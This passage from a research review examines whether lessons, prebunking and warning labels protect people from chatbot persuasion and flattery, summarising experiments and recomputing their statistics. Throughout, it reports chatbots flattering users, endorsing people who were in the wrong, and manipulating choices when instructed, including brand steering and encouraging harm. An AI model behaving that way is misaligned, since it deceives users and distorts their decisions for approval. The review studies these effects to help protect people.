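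For risky questions, such as whether a relative should take a particular drug, the average was 3.12 in the healthy-eating group, 2.69 after the images and 2.42 after the animation. For general questions, such as what gout is, all three groups averaged about 3.9. The lesson therefore made people more selective, whereas the Estonian students who read the long text mainly rejected more good answers. The lesson also improved scores on a short knowledge test, which were 3.14 out of 5 in the healthy-eating group and 4.13 after the animation.

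But nobody in the trial asked ChatGPT anything. The images included examples of questions to try and to avoid, and participants gave their ratings straight afterwards, so the trial shows mainly that people could apply a rule they had just learned. Someone worried about a symptom may not follow it. One practical advantage of the rule over general knowledge about training is that people can apply it before the chatbot writes anything.

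Lessons like these would not help the engineer much, because she has a good reason to ask the bank's chatbot about loans and the danger is in how it answers.

### Isolating knowledge of training

No experiment has shown whether knowing how developers train a model protects people from its persuasion, but researchers could adapt LLMimic to test this. They would randomly assign people to lessons of the same length and format, then have a chatbot try to influence them.

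| Lesson | Content |
|---|---|
| Neutral | A game about healthy eating |
| Training only | The three stages of training, with ordinary examples in place of the persuasive ones |
| Training and tactics | LLMimic in its present form |

Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of knowing about training alone, and comparing the last two would show what learning the tactics adds. A fourth group that learned only the tactics would show whether people who know them benefit from also learning about training.

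Separating the two kinds of content would take some care, because an accurate explanation of feedback training includes the fact that raters often prefer agreeable answers, which is also a warning about flattery. That fact belongs in the training lesson because it explains why models write as they do, but examples of emotional appeals and advice on how to spot them don't belong there.

The researchers would need to test what participants had learned with questions that have right answers. For instance, they could show participants two replies to the same user and ask which one training on people's preferences would favour. As in tests of warnings, they should include some honest chatbots and choices involving real money. They should also have some of the participants talk to the chatbot a week after the lesson, because a lesson that worked only on the first day may have acted as a reminder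 to be careful.

Such an experiment would have to be much bigger than the original. Researchers would need about 310 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an 11-point fall in compliance. If knowledge of training accounted for only half of that fall, they would need about 1,250 in each.

Future studies should also test flattery separately from deliberate persuasion. A lesson on how a model was trained gives people more reason to doubt its praise for their plans than to suspect that a hotel paid to come first in its list of recommendations.

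## Practising against manipulation in advance: inoculation and prebunking

Four of LLMimic's nine tasks dealt with manipulation or persuasion, so its players may have resisted the chatbots because they had just practised with the tactics. Psychologists have studied this kind of practice, which they call inoculation, since the early 1960s. Just as a vaccine exposes the body to a weakened virus, inoculation exposes people to a weak attempt at persuasion so that they can resist a stronger one. Misinformation researchers usually call it prebunking.

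*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) describes inoculation as having two parts. First, a forewarning makes people feel that someone is about to attack their views. Then they see a weakened version of the attack, along with a refutation. A forewarning alone leaves people to think of their own objections, and a lesson in facts doesn't show them how someone might try to mislead them.

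Forewarning the engineer would mean telling her that the bank's chatbot will encourage her to borrow. Teaching her facts would mean showing her the repayments on an £80,000 loan. Inoculating her would mean warning her, then giving her a weak version of the sales pitch, such as "successful firms borrow early", and explaining that it leaves out the firms that borrowed early and failed. She could then use the same objection against a stronger version.

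### From toothbrushing to YouTube

In 1961, William McGuire began publishing experiments on beliefs that almost nobody questions, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. Some participants read arguments for the belief, while others read arguments against it, each followed by a refutation. When participants later read an attack on the belief, those who had read the refuted arguments resisted it better than those who had read only supporting arguments. A more recent replication with 679 people mostly reproduced the original results.

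McGuire thought that inoculation worked only for beliefs that nobody had challenged before. As 1619 Education recounts, the psychologist Sander van der Linden doubted this and tested inoculation on people's views of climate change, which most had already heard challenged. The question matters for chatbots too, because most people who discuss politics or money with one have already heard some of the arguments.

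In 2010 Banas and Rains combined the results of 54 tests of inoculation theory. Inoculation protected people better than giving them arguments for their existing views or no preparation. It also worked about as well against new arguments as against those it had refuted, which is encouraging because nobody can list in advance everything a chatbot might write. But inoculation did not protect people significantly better when it made them feel more threatened, although the theory treats threat as essential.

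Van der Linden and others later tried to protect people against manipulation techniques that recur across many topics, instead of protecting single beliefs. In their browser game Bad News, players spend about 15 minutes gathering followers by spreading fake news, using six techniques that include impersonation, emotional language and conspiracy theories. In a study published in 2019, more than 14,000 players rated the reliability of five news items before and after playing. Their ratings of the three fake items fell by at least 0.30 standard deviations, while their ratings of the two true items changed by no more than 0.04. The study had no comparison group of people who hadn't played, and the players had chosen to answer the survey.

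Roozenbeek and colleagues then made five 90-second videos, each about one technique. In randomized experiments, people watched either one of these or an unrelated video and then judged ten invented social media posts, some of which used the technique. The table shows each video's effect, in standard deviations, on how well people separated manipulative posts from neutral ones.

| Technique in the video | Recognizing the technique | Judging trustworthiness | Deciding what to share |
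|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Incoherence | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The average effect was about 0.50 for recognizing the technique, but only 0.21 for judging trustworthiness and 0.17 for sharing. People who had learned to recognize a technique therefore used that knowledge less when deciding what to trust or share.

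The researchers also ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube. Within a day of watching, some viewers saw a headline that used one of the techniques and had to name the technique. One such headline claimed that the country must choose between better schools and less street crime. Across 22,632 responses, viewers did slightly better than similar users who had not seen a video. The effect was 0.09 on a scale for comparing proportions, just below the 0.10 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect that would matter. If half of the comparison group had answered correctly, this effect would mean about 4.5 more correct answers per 100 people.

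### Skill and suspicion

People who flag more manipulative messages after a lesson may have become better at recognizing them, more suspicious of everything, or both. Researchers can use signal detection theory to measure the two changes separately.

Let H be the share of manipulative messages that someone flags, and F the share of sound messages that she flags by mistake. The function z converts each share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.75) = 0.67. Sensitivity, the ability to tell the two kinds of message apart, is

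d′ = z(H) − z(F).

Response bias, a general readiness or reluctance to flag things, is

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2.

A positive c means that someone is reluctant to flag messages, and a negative c means that they flag them readily. The formulas assume that perceived suspiciousness follows a bell curve for each kind of message, and that the two curves are equally wide. Misinformation researchers usually call sensitivity "discernment".

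Suppose a group takes a course on manipulation. The last column below shows what a real gain in skill might have looked like.

| | Before the course | After the course | If skill had improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative messages flagged (H) | 60% | 75% | 75% |
| Sound messages flagged (F) | 20% | 34% | 20% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| Response bias (c) | 0.29 | −0.13 | 0.08 |

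After the course, people flagged messages on less evidence but were no better at telling them apart. Reporting only the first row would make the course look like a success.

The effect on total mistakes depends on how common manipulation is. If 100 of every 1,000 messages are manipulative, the group would have made 220 mistakes before the course, missing 40 manipulative messages and flagging 180 sound ones. After it, they would make 331, missing 25 manipulative messages and flagging 306 sound ones. The course could still be worthwhile if missing a manipulative message did far more harm than doubting a sound one. The Estonian students who rejected more of ChatGPT's right answers after a lesson may have had a similar problem.

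Many researchers have measured discernment as the difference between people's average ratings of two kinds of message. The psychologist Higham and two colleagues warn that this difference can grow when only response bias has changed. For example, a very trusting person might flag 17% of manipulative messages and 2% of sound ones, a gap of 15 percentage points. If she became more suspicious and flagged 60% and 20%, the gap would grow to 40 points, although d′ would stay at about 1.1.

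### Do the games and videos improve discernment?

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five earlier papers on Bad News and Go Viral!, a similar game about COVID-19. They measured discernment as the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen true item as more reliable than a randomly chosen fake one, which makes fewer assumptions than d′. A score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discernment. They also measured how readily people called news fake in general. The comparison groups played Tetris or did nothing. The table shows how much each group changed between the tests, in standard deviations.

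| | Played a game about fake news | Comparison groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling true news from fake | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.08 (p = .606) |
| Readiness to call news fake | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.41 (p = .012) |

The games clearly made people more suspicious, but their effect on discernment is less certain than the paper's title suggests. The reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to 0.4 for the difference of 0.08, so the games might have had no effect on discernment or a moderately large one.

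Discernment did improve among the players in the large 2019 survey, from 0.88 to 0.91. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham attribute this to the choice of news items. The true items were obviously reliable and the fake ones were ambiguous, so a general rise in suspicion would mostly have lowered ratings of the fake ones. They also point out that most of the Bad News tests contained more fake items than true ones. Some players may have noticed this and expected more fakes the second time.

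Supporters of inoculation responded with *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Both games and videos consistently improved discernment, and neither made people more suspicious in general. This is better evidence than the earlier reanalysis because it covers many more experiments and directly addresses the objection about response bias.

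The psychologist Tom Stafford nevertheless sees a reason for doubt. He notes in *Helping people spot misinformation* that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. If they shared a flaw, such as fake items with unrealistically obvious signs of manipulation, combining them would not remove it. An independent experiment by Hoes and colleagues in 2024 found that participants became more suspicious but no better at telling true information from false.

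*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a separate analysis of individual data from 30 experiments with 30,530 participants, also contradicts Simchon and colleagues. Inoculation and media literacy training made people more likely to call information false but no better at telling true from false. Paying people for correct answers improved their discernment without making them more suspicious. This suggests that some participants already had the skill but needed a reason to use it.

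Most people may not need to be more suspicious. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined results from 194,438 people in 40 countries. Participants already rated true news as much more accurate than false news, by 1.12 standard deviations. They were better at recognizing false news as false than true news as true, so they tended to be too sceptical.

Some lessons seem to increase distrust more than others. *Tune in to the prebunking network!* (2025) reports tests of three inoculation videos. The one about moving the goalposts in an argument appeared to make people distrust sound content as well, but the other two did not.

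### Recognizing a trick and judging the truth

The disagreement may come partly from whether researchers ask people to spot manipulation or falsehood. A post can be true or false whether or not it uses a manipulative technique. In *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024) varied truth and manipulation independently in five studies with 7,286 people. They based their headlines on real true and false news, and wrote them with or without emotional manipulation.

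A video on emotional manipulation helped people spot it, as in earlier research, but they became no better at telling true headlines from false ones. They improved at this only when the researchers combined the video with a prompt to think about accuracy, and the improvement came from believing more of the true headlines. One of the researchers, Stephan Lewandowsky, also took part in the YouTube research and the analysis of 33 experiments, so the result is hard to dismiss as the work of sceptics.

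Recognising a manipulation technique helps people spot falsehoods only to the extent that false messages use it more than true ones do. An angry headline about a factory that poisoned a river, for example, may be accurate. Another critique from Southampton, *Inductive Learning of True and False News Headlines*, argues that the signs taught in inoculation lessons may not reliably separate false news from true, and that lists of such signs can go out of date.

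The choice of test items may explain why inoculation does well in one set of tests and badly in another. If all the unreliable items use the technique taught in the lesson and none of the reliable ones do, people who have learned to spot the technique will appear to have learned to tell good information from bad. This explanation fits the results of Pennycook and colleagues, but it has not settled the dispute.

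Being able to spot manipulative tricks doesn't make someone able to judge whether claims are true, and this is a serious problem for people talking to chatbots. In the *Levers* experiments, chatbots persuaded people mainly by supplying many factual claims, most of them accurate. The engineer could search such a conversation for emotional language and false choices, find none, and conclude that nobody was trying to influence her.

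### How long the protection lasts

Inoculation is usually said to last about two weeks. The clearest evidence on how long the effect of the game Bad News lasts comes from two small experiments by Maertens and colleagues, with 54 to 60 people in each group. In one, participants rated news items straight after playing and again one, five and 13 weeks later, and the effect was still present at 13 weeks. In the other, participants rated items straight after playing and then not until nine weeks later, when the effect had almost gone. The repeated tests seem to have worked as boosters by reminding people of what they had learned.

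In Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's reanalysis, playing Bad News did not improve discernment at any point in either experiment, so the effect that lasted or faded was suspicion. If they are right, a booster would renew people's suspicion without making them more skilled. In the analysis of 30 experiments, however, discernment improved after three to four weeks in the studies that followed people that long, although people also became more suspicious.

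Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer*, a summary of newer research, reports that protection is modest and fades fairly quickly without reinforcement, and that short videos worked as well as long ones. Brief reminders would therefore be easy to repeat, but a user who saw one every fortnight might soon stop watching.

### What carries over to a conversation

In most of this research, people were asked to judge separate posts or headlines. A conversation with a chatbot is harder to judge, because the same paragraph can contain both help and influence. The bank's chatbot might correct the engineer's tax calculation and, in the next sentence, suggest a larger loan. If she dismisses the whole reply as manipulation, she loses the correction. General suspicion therefore does her more harm with a useful assistant than with a stream of news she doesn't need.

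Unlike a headline, a chatbot can also reply to a reader's objections. If the engineer uses her prepared point about firms that borrowed early and failed, the chatbot could agree with her and then list ways her plan differs from theirs. The finding that inoculation protects against new arguments gives some hope, but it comes mainly from tests using attacks that researchers wrote in advance.

People may also apply what they have learned unevenly. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes myside bias, the tendency to accept information that agrees with one's own views, from discernment and general suspicion. After a lesson on manipulation, the engineer might check every criticism of her plan for tricks but accept praise unchecked.

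A lesson on persuasion by chatbots could address some of these problems. It could show people a list of accurate facts in favour of a loan, then reveal what the list left out and let them practise asking for the other side. This would inoculate them against the selective use of facts, which seems to matter more in current models than emotional tricks. No experiment described here has tested such a lesson.

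Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, proposes a broader course based on inoculation theory. It would expose learners to a model's failures, including flattery and confident errors, in increasingly serious tasks. Learners would start out enthusiastic, become disillusioned when a model fails them, and then learn when to accept an answer, when to check it and when to ask an expert. Komissarov argues that instruction cannot replace the experience of disillusionment, because people who have only heard about a model's errors are less resistant than people who have been fooled by them.

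The evidence for this is very limited. It consists of informal observations from teaching, mainly an online course with 57 students, and two short accounts of individuals. One student let a model design a whole program and found it "humiliating" when the program failed in a live demonstration. Afterwards the student designed the structure personally and used the model for smaller parts. Another student had a statistical method praised by a model that missed a basic error, which a classmate spotted at once. The student then began routinely asking the model what was wrong with an approach before asking whether it was good. Komissarov acknowledges that there was no comparison group or validated test.

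The theoretical support is also weaker than it looks. Komissarov compares telling students that models make errors with the supporting arguments in McGuire's experiments, which protected people less well than attacks presented with refutations. But those arguments supported what people already believed, whereas a lesson about errors teaches students to be careful, which makes it more like a forewarning. Komissarov also expects failures by a talking model to protect people better because they feel more threatening, but Banas and Rains found no significant link between greater threat and greater resistance.

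Komissarov knows of no evidence that understanding how models work makes people less likely to treat them as human, and suggests a trial that would help to show what experience adds. Researchers would randomly assign people to an inoculation course, ordinary instruction or no course, then observe how they used AI some time later. Komissarov also suggests a game in which players create flattering and misleading AI replies, much as Bad News players create fake news.

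### A briefing beforehand or a warning during the chat

Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, tested prebunking in live conversations with a chatbot. They randomly assigned 150 Americans to five groups of 30. Everyone used GPT-4o to plan a trip to Paris and then research a work presentation. The researchers instructed the chatbot to use one of five manipulative patterns in ten of its 28 messages: flattery, favouring a brand, claiming human experiences, slipping in an unrequested topic or encouraging something harmful. Each of these messages led to a choice. In one, the chatbot praised a hotel as "a boutique gem" and gave a single plain sentence to another that was cheaper and had higher ratings.

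Two groups read a briefing on the five patterns before they began, and one of them also wrote an example of a manipulative message. For two other groups, a second AI monitored the conversation. When it detected a pattern, a cartoon dog barked, named the suspected pattern and asked a question about the message. One group could dismiss this warning, while the other had to write a reply before continuing. All participants could flag any message they thought was manipulative.

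| Group | Followed the chatbot's steering | Flagged manipulative messages |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing an example | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warning they could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warning they had to answer | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the warning that people could dismiss made a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. Of the people who received it, 13% chose the worse hotel, compared with 50% of those with no protection. Requiring people to write an answer did not make the warning more effective, perhaps because it interrupted them too much, though the researchers did not measure this.

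The briefings may still have worked despite this result. Without the correction, the averages and standard deviations imply that the simple briefing reduced compliance by 2 to 21 percentage points (95% confidence interval), and that the dismissable warning could have been from 4 points worse than the simple briefing to 17 points better. With 30 people in each group, the experiment was too small to show whether it is better to prepare people beforehand or to warn them at the time. The briefing without the writing exercise was also closer to a lesson about tactics than to full inoculation, which would include refuting a weakened example.

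Each person in the dismissable-warning group received about 13 warnings in 28 messages, and roughly a third of them were false alarms when judged against the planned manipulation. People who see warnings this often may become generally cautious. Testing this would require comparing how often each group followed the chatbot's honest suggestions. The conversations included choices after ordinary messages, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues report compliance only for the manipulative ones. The lower compliance figure could therefore reflect better discernment or the same general suspicion that critics found in Bad News players. Participants also didn't have to pay for the hotel, so they had little to lose by accepting or rejecting advice.

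Participants in the experiment rarely identified manipulation while it was happening, and four out of five flagged none of the manipulative messages. The dismissable warning changed people's choices, but they did not flag significantly more messages or report greater awareness of manipulation afterwards. Recognizing an attempt also did not guarantee resistance. Messages in which the chatbot claimed human experiences attracted the most flags, at 14%, yet people followed 73.3% of the suggestions in them.

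People rarely flagged flattery (4%), and they followed 77% of the suggestions that came with a compliment, the highest rate for any pattern. This comparison was exploratory. The chatbot never made the same suggestions without compliments, so people may have followed them because they thought the suggestions were good.

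## Why flattery can work on people who know it is flattery

Someone who doubts an argument for a tax cut can look for evidence elsewhere, but people may be reluctant to check a compliment because it is about them and they usually want it to be true. To check the bank chatbot's claim that 5% is a cautious estimate, the engineer would have to look for reasons to think less of her own plan. She may know that models flatter people and still not want to do that.

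Someone who decides that a chatbot is flattering her may think less of the chatbot, less of the plan it praised, or both. Much of the research on flattery is about the difference between these two reactions.

### Praise that people know is meaningless

In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people play a guessing game with a computer, which tried to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. Some players received praise that seemed sincere, others received praise they knew was unrelated to their performance, and the rest received neutral feedback. The players who knew their praise was meaningless were still in a better mood than the neutral group, rated their own performance higher and liked the computer more. They responded much like the players whose praise seemed sincere.

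With about 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between the effects of sincere and meaningless praise. It therefore suggests that empty praise has some effect, but not that knowing it is empty makes no difference. Nass's book *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop* adds that people considered a flattering computer as smart as an accurate one, even though the researchers had told them that the flattering computer could not evaluate their work.

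*Sincere praise and flattery* reports a more mixed result from an experiment in which a face on a screen praised people. They recognized the insincere praise as flattery and rated it as less reliable than the sincere praise. It made them less happy than sincere praise did but happier than they were in a control condition, so recognizing the flattery seems to have removed only some of the pleasure.

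Experience with computers may not protect people from flattery. *Virtual Bystanders in a Language Lesson* describes a study by Johnson and colleagues in which people responded to a computer's flattery as they would to a human's, but only if they had a lot of computer experience. Using computers often is different from knowing why a program praises people, so this is only weak evidence that technical people are not immune.

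### A good impression that outlasts the correction

The marketing researchers Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta studied flattery with an obvious motive. They distinguished an explicit attitude, which is a person's considered opinion, from an implicit attitude, which is a quick, automatic reaction. They expected people who saw through a compliment to correct their explicit attitude but not their implicit one.

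In experiments by HKUST researchers, participants read a department store leaflet that complimented their fashion sense (HKUST, 2010). Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far* reports that participants overwhelmingly recognized that the store was trying to sell them clothes. Even so, those given only five seconds to answer each question rated the leaflet and the store's sincerity much more favourably than those who could take their time.

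In another experiment, participants chose between a coupon from the flattering store and one from a store that had not flattered them. Of those who chose right after reading the leaflets, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who chose three days later. Chan and Sengupta suggest that after three days the considered opinion, which included the correction, came to mind less easily, while the good impression remained. Participants may also just have remembered the flattering store better. Either way, recognizing the flattery did little to protect people who chose later.

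A writing exercise provides the strongest evidence that the listener's wishes matter. The leaflet had less effect on people who first wrote about a trait they valued in themselves, and more effect on people who first wrote about something they wanted to change. Neither exercise taught them anything about the store. By analogy, the engineer might be more open to the chatbot's praise after a week of investor rejections than after lunch with a colleague who admires her work, though she understands reward models equally well on both days.

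### When a chatbot takes the user's side

A chatbot can also flatter people by agreeing that they were right. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models accounts of quarrels from a Reddit forum where other members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51% of cases.

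They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being in such a quarrel and read an AI's reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. One version of the AI approved of what they had done and the other disapproved. The table shows the difference between the two versions, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
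|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply credited to an AI or a human | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Of the participants who had received an approving reply, 50% apologized or admitted fault in their messages to the other person in the conflict, compared with 75% of those who had received a disapproving one. Participants also trusted the approving AI more, rated its replies more highly and were more willing to use it again.

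The middle experiment shows a gap between people's opinion of an adviser and its influence on them. Participants trusted a reply less and thought it was worse when the researchers said it came from an AI instead of a human. But this did not detectably change the reply's effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends.

All these effects remained after Cheng and colleagues controlled for people's familiarity with AI. But random assignment already makes the groups about equally familiar with AI, so this result is weak evidence about whether familiarity protects people. A better test is whether approval affected familiar people less. Cheng and colleagues also tested whether personal traits changed the effect. Approval remained the dominant influence, though people with positive attitudes to AI were more affected in one experiment. None of this directly tests the effect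 of understanding how language models work, because someone can use ChatGPT every day without having heard of a reward model.

The experiments also had no neutral chatbot. If a neutral reply would have left people halfway between the two groups, flattery would account for only half of each difference, and criticism for the other half. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral version but found that people often took neutral replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) does include a neutral version, comparing an agreeable AI with one that presents several perspectives without taking sides.

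### Sycophancy blindness

People often fail to see an agreeable chatbot as biased, a tendency researchers call sycophancy blindness. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Rathje and colleagues had people talk to chatbots that agreed or disagreed with them. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, participants tended to see the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. The agreeable chatbots made participants' attitudes more extreme and raised their opinion of themselves, while the disagreeable ones made their attitudes less extreme and less certain.

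A user who thinks she is right will see a chatbot's agreement as accurate. She could get the same reply from an honest chatbot that bases its answer on the evidence as from a sycophantic one that repeats her view. She can therefore believe that models flatter people and still think each reply she gets is fair. Cheng and colleagues found that participants' comments often described approving chatbots as "objective" or "honest".

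Ordinary chatbots may also gain approval through flattery that users don't notice. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an unmodified AI with an objective version and two sycophantic ones. Users gave the objective version the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction, and rated the unmodified AI about the same as the sycophantic versions. The versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions.

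People do sometimes notice when a chatbot flatters them. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), trust rose as replies went from critical to neutral or supportive, then fell when they became openly sycophantic. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examined posts and comments by 54,014 Reddit users from the second half of 2025, and found people who had caught ChatGPT flattering them. Some noticed stock phrases of praise, and others asked several models the same question or pretended to be someone else. One person who was starting a business deliberately suggested weak ideas and found that ChatGPT supported them all.

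The engineer could test the chatbot by asking about a version of her plan that assumed 30% of farms would subscribe. If it called that version cautious too, she would learn that she couldn't rely on its approval. She could do this without knowing anything about how language models are trained.

But people on a forum about ChatGPT are more likely than most to notice its habits, and their posts don't show whether noticing changed their decisions. Noshin and colleagues also found people who wanted the validation, including some who were isolated or recovering from trauma. Allan Brooks and Eugene Torres, whose long conversations with ChatGPT drew them into delusions, both came to suspect that it was flattering them but carried on. Two cases can't show how often this happens, or whether their suspicion helped them later.

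### Warning people that a chatbot flatters

Lujain Ibrahim, Myra Cheng and colleagues tested warnings in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They asked 2,610 people to spend eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. One group saw no notice, and each of the others saw a different banner above the chat throughout.

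The simplest banner said only that the chatbot was an AI. A second added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The third also said that this had harmed users' relationships and well-being. The table shows each banner's effect in standard deviations compared with no banner. The last two rows include 95% confidence intervals.

| | AI banner | Flattery banner | Flattery and harm banner |
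|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in its integrity | No clear effect | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its ability | No clear effect | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | No clear effect | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | No clear effect | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling in the right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to make amends | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

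The two warnings about flattery lowered people's opinion of the chatbot but did not reliably change how right they felt or whether they wanted to make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that such warnings may give people a false sense of protection.

Their own test does not fully support the claim that the warnings had no influence. Like Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, they decided in advance how large an effect would matter. To rule out such an effect, the confidence interval had to exclude any improvement of 0.15 standard deviations or more. Of the four intervals for the two flattery warnings, three include improvements of more than 0.15, and only the one for the harm banner's effect on making amends meets the requirement. The AI banner also meets it for making amends, but its interval for feeling in the right reaches 0.15 after rounding.

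The experiment was too small to give a clear answer. With about 650 people in each group, the intervals extend about 0.11 either side of the estimate, so only an estimated improvement below about 0.04 could have met the requirement. The gap between opinion and influence is also less certain than it looks. The flattery banner lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 and the feeling of being right by 0.08. Only the first result is statistically significant, but the two differ by just 0.03.

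Everyone in the experiment talked to a flattering chatbot, so the results don't show how much the flattery influenced them. Cheng and colleagues' live chats provide a rough estimate. Their reported interval implies that the approving and disapproving versions differed by about 0.6 standard deviations in how right they made people feel. A warning that halved this difference would have an effect of 0.3, which the intervals for both flattery banners rule out. But if half of the difference came from criticism, flattery would account for only 0.3, and a warning that halved that would have an effect of 0.15, which neither interval rules out.

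Ye, Kraut and Rathje (2026) found a clearer gap in *Individual-level interventions against sycophantic AI reduce its appeal but not its persuasiveness*. They tested interventions that included a written warning and a video. The pooled effect was g = −0.23 on how objective people thought the chatbot was and g = −0.04 on how much it changed their attitudes, where g is d with a small correction for sample size. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite Marvel and Ju (2026), who found that warning labels did not reduce sycophantic AI's tendency to make people overconfident in political discussions.

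Taken together, the studies make a large protective effect unlikely. A small one remains possible, especially in personal conflicts.

### Agreeable chatbots that moderate people's choices

Using a flattering chatbot does not necessarily leave people worse off than using none. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give to another person and how to update an estimate. Participants first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

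They measured polarization as the gap between people who initially leaned in opposite directions. Suppose people inclined to give little average £2 and people inclined to give more average £5, a gap of £3. If a conversation with a chatbot moves the averages to £2.30 and £4.70, the gap shrinks to £2.40 and the choices are less polarized.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It raised 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, and its language was more flattering than critical in all 30 decisions. Yet it reduced polarization by 0.22 standard deviations and improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on problems with right answers. Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's useful information outweighed its bias. Even a one-sided reply can include a consideration the user had missed.

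Of 249 researchers in the social and computer sciences, 82.3% had wrongly predicted that the chatbot would make choices more polarized.

Sycophancy still affected people. The more sycophantic chatbot reduced polarization less than the ordinary one did, though it didn't clearly increase polarization compared with no chatbot. Participants also found it less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one. This fits with Cheng's finding that people preferred approval to disapproval, because someone can like agreement without always wanting more of it.

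Conlon and Schwardmann's results differ from Cheng's partly because Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chatbot with no chatbot. Their participants also made less personal decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear difference between moral and non-moral problems, but deciding how much money to give a stranger threatens a person's pride less than deciding whether she wronged a friend. People who have just encountered a problem may also be less attached to their initial view. The engineer has spent months on her plan, so a counterargument that persuades a participant to change an investment in an experiment may not persuade her.

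A warning that makes people ignore an ordinary chatbot's whole reply could leave them worse off if the chatbot's information helps them more than its flattery harms them.

### Why warnings seem to work better in politics

Orchinik and Rand estimate that their general warning cut political persuasion by about half, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure of a chatbot's instructions cut it by about as much. But warnings about flattery appear to do almost nothing. Part of this contrast comes from how researchers describe the results, since a percentage reduction depends on how much persuasion there was to begin with.

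The next table gives the results in standard deviations. A positive number means the warning reduced the chatbot's influence. The numbers for the political results are rough calculations from the reported confidence intervals and group sizes.

| Warning | Outcome | Reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| General warning about language models | Views on housing, including a donation | 0.15 (0.06 to 0.24) |
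| General warning about language models | Answers to 15 political questions | 0.14 (0.00 to 0.27) |
| Disclosure of the chatbot's instructions | Support for a policy | 0.35 (0.22 to 0.47) |
| Flattery banner | Feeling in the right | 0.08 (−0.03 to 0.19) |
| Flattery banner | Willingness to make amends | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
| Flattery and harm banner | Feeling in the right | 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.20) |
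| Flattery and harm banner | Willingness to make amends | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

The general political warning did not clearly work better than the flattery warnings. Its effects look somewhat too large in this comparison because the political researchers adjusted for people's starting views, which reduces the variation the effects are divided by. That adjustment also makes small effects easier to detect. Ibrahim and colleagues asked people how right they felt only after the conversation, so existing differences between people made their estimates less precise.

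Disclosing the instructions seems to have worked better than the flattery banners, perhaps because people had to look at the disclosure for at least ten seconds before chatting. Ibrahim and colleagues put their warnings only in a banner, which some people may have ignored. But inattention cannot be the whole explanation, because people evidently noticed the warnings and other measures in Ye, Kraut and Rathje's experiments. They saw the chatbot as less objective as a result, but their attitudes still changed about as much.

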